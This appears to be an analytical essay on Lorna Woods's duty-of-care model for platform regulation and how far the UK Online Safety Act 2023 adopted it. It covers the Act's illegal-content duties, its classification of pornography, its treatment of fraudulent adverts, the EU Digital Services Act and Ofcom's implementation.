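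In Europe, a host can lose its immunity by playing an active role that gives it knowledge of users' content or control over it. A duty to look for illegal material would increase both. Suppose a man sues a platform over a defamatory post and argues that its filters and moderators prove that it controls what users see. The platform replies that the law made it install the filters. If the court accepts his argument, obeying the duty has exposed the platform to damages, but if it accepts the platform's, claimants lose an argument that has worked before. In the Estonian litigation behind *Delfi v Estonia*, the claimant used a news site's word filter as evidence that the site controlled its readers' comments.

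Keller predicted that legislators would avoid the question, or would make compliance a condition of immunity without working out the details. She was concerned about duties to monitor, and did not think better complaints procedures would cause much trouble.

Woods does not seem to have published a reply. The closest is the argument she and Perrin had already made, that immunity for users' posts can coexist with duties about the service, but it doesn't settle how a judge should treat the filter. The problem is smaller for Woods's duty than for one built around monitoring, because a platform that removes a like counter or slows down forwarding learns nothing new about any particular post. She would still need an answer for child abuse images and other material that she expects platforms to look for.

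### Safe services and hazardous spaces

Luke Price thinks the law should require more of platforms. In *Platform responsibility for online harms* (2022), he objects that the draft Online Safety Bill treated them as service providers hosting content. He argues that platforms also create spaces where people interact, through their architecture and algorithms, and that these spaces have their own hazards. He would add responsibility for these spaces to the Bill's risk assessment duties.

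For example, a list of suggested friends, a location tag and an open group chat might each pass a safety check but together help a stranger find a child. Price is criticising the Bill, and Woods can accept most of what he says. In her 2021 chapter she already allows for how different features interact, and she had compared platforms to public places from the start. His wording may still be an improvement, because a company told to make its "service" safe could check the features one at a time and miss what they do together.

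### Can the model travel?

Woods and Perrin soon proposed the duty of care outside Britain. Carnegie UK (2019) proposed it to the Irish government in April 2019. In another submission, Carnegie UK recommended it to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation as a workable approach based on principles.

Germany is a harder test because it had already chosen to regulate the removal of unlawful posts. In 2021 Woods and Bernd Holznagel published an article in *Juristenzeitung* whose German title, as listed by the University of Essex, translates roughly as "Protecting legal interests on the internet: regulation through duties of care in England and Germany". The title uses one word, *Sorgfaltspflichten* (duties of care), for both countries, but the word can cover very different obligations. Germany's 2017 Act imposed a duty to handle complaints about unlawful posts, which begins only when somebody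 complains, whereas Woods's duty applies while the company is still designing a feature.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 comes closer to her model. Its duties depend on the type and size of the service. A platform with 45 million active monthly users counts as "very large" and has extra duties, according to *Whitepaper Plattformregulierung*, a guide by the German law firm SKW Schwarz. Articles 34 and 35 require such a platform to assess the systemic risks that arise from its design, its functioning and how people use it. It must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include changing its recommendation software.

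The EU's procedure resembles the one Woods recommends, although this doesn't show that the EU took it from her. Her duty would also require small services to do a risk assessment. The EU's systemic risks include damage to elections and public debate, which don't fit easily into her victim-based list.

The EU also legislated on two of the difficulties above. Under Article 7, a provider does not lose its immunity solely because it looks for illegal content in good faith or takes measures to comply with the law. That protects the platform in Keller's lawsuit but puts the claimant at some disadvantage. Article 17 requires a platform that demotes a post for breaking its terms to tell the user and give reasons, so the nurse would at least find out why so few people had read her account.

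## Does Woods think the Online Safety Act adopted her model?

Woods thinks the Online Safety Act adopted her model only in part. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce risks under Ofcom's supervision, as she had proposed, but it lacks the single general duty at the centre of her model. She has not disowned the Act, and is principal adviser to the Online Safety Act Network, which coordinates British civil society organisations while Ofcom puts the Act into effect. In its *Response to the Australian Government's Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act*, the Network describes the 2018 proposal as the Act's framework. Woods's academic articles since 2024 are more critical. In them, she and her co-authors argue that the Act regulates content in practice.

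### What the Act requires

The Act covers user-to-user services, where people post material that other users may encounter, and search services. It applies to foreign companies if they have sufficient links with the UK, such as a significant number of British users.

Each provider has several duties. According to Open Rights Group's *Free expression online*, every user-to-user service must assess the risk of illegal content, deal with that content, let users report it, handle complaints, protect free expression and privacy, and keep records. Services that children are likely to use must also assess and reduce the risks to children.

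How much a provider must do depends on the type of content. Parliament listed "priority" offences, which include child abuse images, fraud and extreme pornography. A user-to-user service must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering such material. For other illegal content, it needs a system for removing items swiftly once it knows about them. Search services have a weaker duty to minimise the risk that users will encounter illegal content.

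The Act also puts the user-to-user services with the most users or the most significant features in Category 1, large search engines in Category 2A, and other sizeable user-to-user services in Category 2B. Only Category 1 services must enforce their own terms consistently and give adults tools for filtering certain lawful content.

Ofcom sets out the detail in codes of practice. A company can meet its safety duties by following the codes, or it can use other measures if it justifies them. Ofcom can order corrections and impose fines. In serious cases it can ask a court to make other businesses withdraw their services from an offending platform. This last power resembles the middle course Woods suggested in 2021.

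### One duty or many?

Before the Act passed, Carnegie UK's *Is the regime systemic?* objected that the draft Bill had no overarching duty. Such a duty, it argued, would have made it clear that an operator's obligation is towards the safety of its users.

Woods developed the objection with Rys Farthing, the director of the think tank Reset Australia, in *The dangers of pluralisation* (2024). The piece is a commentary in The Policymaker, not a research article, for Australian readers, whose government was considering a duty of care. Its table of British duties appears to follow an earlier version of the Bill, since it includes risk assessments for adults, but the argument does not depend on this.

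Farthing and Woods argue first that separate duties leave gaps. Suppose a video app plays one cooking clip after another and keeps a 13-year-old awake until two in the morning. Woods's general duty would require the company to consider whether autoplay causes foreseeable harm. It is unclear which of the Act's duties the company has broken, because the clips themselves are harmless.

Farthing and Woods also think that duties tied to kinds of content make companies assess their systems too late, after users have filled them. A company decides how its recommendations will work and how many moderators to hire before it knows what people will post. This objection is less convincing, because a company can predict that a feed favouring angry replies will attract some illegal abuse, and the Act requires risk assessments to cover a service's design and operation. But predicting what people will post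 does not help with the cooking clips, because the harm does not come from a listed kind of content.

Farthing and Woods say that technology companies preferred separate duties because these narrowed their obligations. Duties tied to defined content also partly address the criticism that a general duty was too vague.

### Eight kinds of pornography

In *Pornography, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the need for further reform*, McGlynn, Woods and Antoniou (2024) examined how the classes work for pornography. They found that the Act's duties and the older criminal law together produce eight classifications of it.

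| Kind of pornography | Status | Main duty of a user-to-user service |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse material | Priority illegal | Prevent users from encountering it |
| Obscene material encouraging child sexual abuse | Priority illegal | Prevent users from encountering it |
| Extreme pornography | Priority illegal | Prevent users from encountering it |
| Intimate images shared without consent | Priority illegal | Prevent users from encountering it |
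| Obscene but not extreme material | Other illegal | Remove it swiftly once aware of it |
| Material that is illegal to distribute offline without a classification | Unclear | Unclear |
| Lawful pornography, where children may see it | Harmful to children | Prevent children from encountering it, using highly effective age checks |
| Lawful pornography that adults view | Lawful | Enforce its own terms (Category 1 only) |

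The first four of the eight classifications share the same basic duty, so there are fewer than eight separate sets of rules. Deciding which classification a video belongs in is harder.

A site's duties over a staged video of one performer strangling another depend on how dangerous the act looks. If it looks life-threatening, the video can count as extreme pornography, and the site must try to prevent anyone from seeing it. If it looks less dangerous, the video may still be obscene, because English law does not let people consent to actual bodily harm for sexual gratification, but the site has to remove it only after learning that it is there. Ofcom's draft guidance would have moved more videos into the second group by treating an act as life-threatening only if it was "extreme, persistent" and a credible threat to life. McGlynn and colleagues point out that neither the legislation's explanatory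 notes nor the prosecutors' guidance sets the threshold so high.

A site may well promote both videos under the same category label and through the same recommendations. Under Woods's model, the regulator would look at those features, whichever side of the line each video fell on.

Another difficulty is that the Act defines illegal content as content that "amounts to" an offence, but criminal law generally punishes what somebody does with an image, not the image itself. Ofcom's draft guidance suggested that a service consider the evidence of a crime each time somebody posts an intimate image, which is the item-by-item judgement that a systems-based law was supposed to avoid. A service could therefore know that an image first appeared without the woman's consent and still have no obligation to remove a later copy.

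The Act's effect on lawful pornography depends largely on each site's terms of service. Many sites carry large amounts of material that their terms already ban, so consistent enforcement could change a great deal. But the Act sets no minimum standard for those terms, and a site could comply by rewriting them to permit what it already shows.

McGlynn and colleagues would define priority content more broadly, without tying it to particular crimes. As long as the list of crimes remains, they would add the main obscenity offence to it. They would also rewrite obscenity law to focus on harm to society and equality instead of whether material tends to "deprave and corrupt" its audience. They want the law on extreme pornography to cover incest material. They also want Ofcom to press companies on safe design, make search engines offer more than a "safe search" setting and treat strangulation videos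 as a serious risk.

Some of these reforms would make the Act more dependent on content. Adding an offence to the priority list, for example, would protect more people but also give companies another legal category to identify. The authors seem to accept this as a practical fix to a law they would have designed differently. According to Durham University's *Pornography and law reform*, the government's Independent Porn Review later recommended stronger rules on incest and strangulation material, based partly on McGlynn's testimony.

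### Which adverts does the Act cover?

Woods had always treated advertising as part of the service, but the draft Bill excluded paid adverts. Consumer groups, financial organisations and mental health charities campaigned against the exclusion, and in 2022 the government added duties on fraudulent adverts. These duties form Part 3, Chapter 5 of the Act.

In *Advertising and the Online Safety Act 2023*, Woods and Antoniou (2026) accept that Parliament did not intend the Act to be a general advertising law. They ask whether the Act still produced a coherent, limited settlement for adverts, and conclude that the settlement is partial and unstable.

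Under Chapter 5, a Category 1 service must use proportionate systems to prevent people from encountering fraudulent adverts, to limit how long the adverts stay up and to remove them swiftly once it knows about them. Its terms of service must also describe any technology it uses to look for them. What is proportionate depends on how much harm the adverts could do and how much control the service has over where they appear. Category 2A search engines have similar duties.

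Chapter 5 covers only the fraud and financial offences it lists, so an advert for illegal drugs falls outside it. It also exempts smaller services. The Act allowed ministers to put a service in Category 1 because it was risky, but the thresholds they chose seem likely to capture only large services.

These duties are also slow to take effect. Ofcom has to name the services in each category and write a code before it can enforce the duties. In November 2025 it planned to publish the register of services around July 2026 and did not expect the fraud code to take effect until mid-2027. Meanwhile, the Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's self-regulator, passes reports of scam adverts to platforms but cannot compel them to act. It reported in February 2025 that platforms had responded to 71% of its alerts within 48 hours and had not responded to 13%.

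### Is an advertiser a "user"?

The Act's general duties on illegal content have been enforceable since 17 March 2025. On social networks they cover "user-generated content", meaning material that a user creates, uploads or shares on the service and that other users may encounter. Whether they cover paid adverts therefore depends on whether an advertiser counts as a user.

Woods and Antoniou set out two readings of how the Act applies to adverts. On the narrow reading, advertisers are customers of the advertising system, not users of the network, and only Chapter 5 applies to their adverts. This fits what the government said it wanted, and Ofcom appears to follow it in its publications. On the broad reading, advertisers are users too, because the Act's definition of a user excludes people acting in the course of the provider's own business, such as its staff, but not advertisers. A social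 network would then have to deal with adverts for guns, drugs and deepfake pornography, and keep pornographic adverts away from children.

The text supports each reading to some extent. When the government revised the Bill, it removed the exclusion of paid adverts for user-to-user services but kept it for search, which suggests that the general duties now cover adverts on social networks. However, Chapter 5 applies to an advert on a social network only if the advert is not user-generated. If advertisers are users, most of these adverts are user-generated, so Chapter 5 would cover few of them, and courts are reluctant to read a statute in a way that makes part of it almost pointless.

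Woods and Antoniou acknowledge that the broad reading would greatly narrow Chapter 5, but argue that the public would lose little protection against scams because fraud is also a priority offence under the general duties. This answers the practical objection better than the legal one. They recommend that Ofcom adopt the broad reading in its guidance, at least where an advertiser supplies material to the same interface that ordinary users see, and accept that the courts would have the final say.

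### One scam advert in three places

Suppose a fraudster buys an advert on a large social network in Category 1. The advert shows a fake video of a television presenter promising a 20% monthly return on cryptocurrency.

Once the fraud code is in force, the network will need systems to keep the advert out and to remove it quickly if it gets through. This duty covers what people see in the feed, not the fraudster's website. Until the code is in force, on the narrow reading, the network has no enforceable duty under the Act to deal with the advert. On the broad reading, it has had one since March 2025. If an influencer made the same pitch in an ordinary post, the general duties would apply on either reading.

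The fraudster then pays a large search engine to show the advert to people looking for investments. The general duties expressly exclude paid adverts on search services, whether or not the advertiser is a user. The search engine has no enforceable duty until the fraud code takes effect. Its duty will then extend slightly further than the social network's, because it will include the click from the results page to the bogus site, though not the form the victim fills in there.

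Finally, the fraudster places the advert on a newspaper's website through an automated auction. The Act does not apply here, because neither the newspaper nor the companies running the auction are providing a user-to-user or search service.

Woods and Antoniou consider the delivery system the Act's largest omission in advertising, and the newspaper case illustrates this. They distinguish fraudulent adverts from "ad fraud", in which people exploit the system that places adverts and counts views. A fraudster can use bots to fake clicks, or stack several adverts in one space and charge for all of them although only the top one is visible. Poorly supervised placement can also send advertisers' money to sites that carry terrorist or child abuse material. Chapter 5 mostly does not address these problems.

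In one respect, the Act replaced a law closer to Woods's model. Until July 2025, video-sharing platforms established in the UK had to make uploaders declare any advertising in a video, and had to label it for viewers. The Act repealed those rules without including similar ones. The government had also launched an Online Advertising Programme to review the whole market, but Woods and Antoniou found that its taskforce concentrated on content too. Its most concrete result was a voluntary charter on fraud.

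### Design rules for children

British law already regulated design without starting from classes of content, through the Age Appropriate Design Code. Woods described the Code in *The UK's Approach to Regulation of Digital Platforms* (2021). The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, wrote the Code under the Data Protection Act 2018. It applies to online services that children are likely to use, even if not aimed at them. Companies had until September 2021 to prepare.

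The Code has 15 principles, beginning with the best interests of the child. Privacy settings should be high and location tracking off by default. A company should profile children only if they opt in and it has protected them from any harmful effects. It should not nudge children into turning off protections. The Code leaves companies to assess the risks and choose the safeguards and technology, much as they would under Woods's duty of care.

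The Code could help the 13-year-old watching cooking clips. If the app tracks her viewing habits to keep her awake, it may be using her personal data in a way that harms her well-being, whatever the clips contain. But the Code is part of data protection law, so it would be less useful if the app played the same clips to everyone. It also doesn't deal directly with what other users say to her.

Four months after the Act became law, Woods returned to the subject in "Regulating to Minimise Harm to Children and Young People", a chapter in Setty, Gordon and Nottingham's *Children, young people and online harms* (2024).

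### Do other scholars agree?

Victoria Nash and Lisa Felton of the Oxford Internet Institute reached a similar view while Parliament was still debating the legislation. In *Online Safety Bill* (2023), they wrote that the Bill tried to regulate both content and systems and "does neither very well". They wanted the law to hold platforms responsible for their decisions about design, moderation and governance. They also warned that overzealous enforcement could restrict free expression and access to information, particularly for children and teenagers.

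After the Act passed, Nash and Felton found in *Treating the symptoms or the disease?* (2024) that it included some measures on platform design but did not fully embrace a design-based approach. They attribute this to a "legacy focus on content controls" and think it may make the Act less effective as services change. McGlynn, Woods and Antoniou predict much the same for pornography.

They differ more over small platforms. In 2023 Nash and Felton suggested that tiering obligations by a service's size and reach might be more proportionate. Woods and Antoniou criticise the Act for leaving small but risky services out of its fraud duties. A small forum might still direct many of its users to scams, so size is a poor measure of danger, although it is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford.

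### How far has Ofcom met her criticisms?

The duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, four months after those on illegal content. In its guidance for that stage, Ofcom moved somewhat closer to Woods's position by telling providers to consider their revenue model when assessing risks to children, for much the same reasons Woods had given. But the assessment still concerns harmful content, and Ofcom said it had no power to ban "surveillance advertising", which targets people by tracking them.

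Ofcom could address more of her criticisms without a new statute. It could adopt the broad reading of "user", though the courts could reject that reading, and it could recommend more design changes in its codes. A general duty of care would require Parliament to amend the Act.

British politicians have turned to a different remedy, a ban on social media for under-16s. The Open University's *Would an under 16 social media ban be the big red button* asks whether calls for a ban reflect declining confidence in the Online Safety Act, which is not yet fully in force. A ban could keep some children off a badly designed service, but the company could leave the design unchanged for everyone else.
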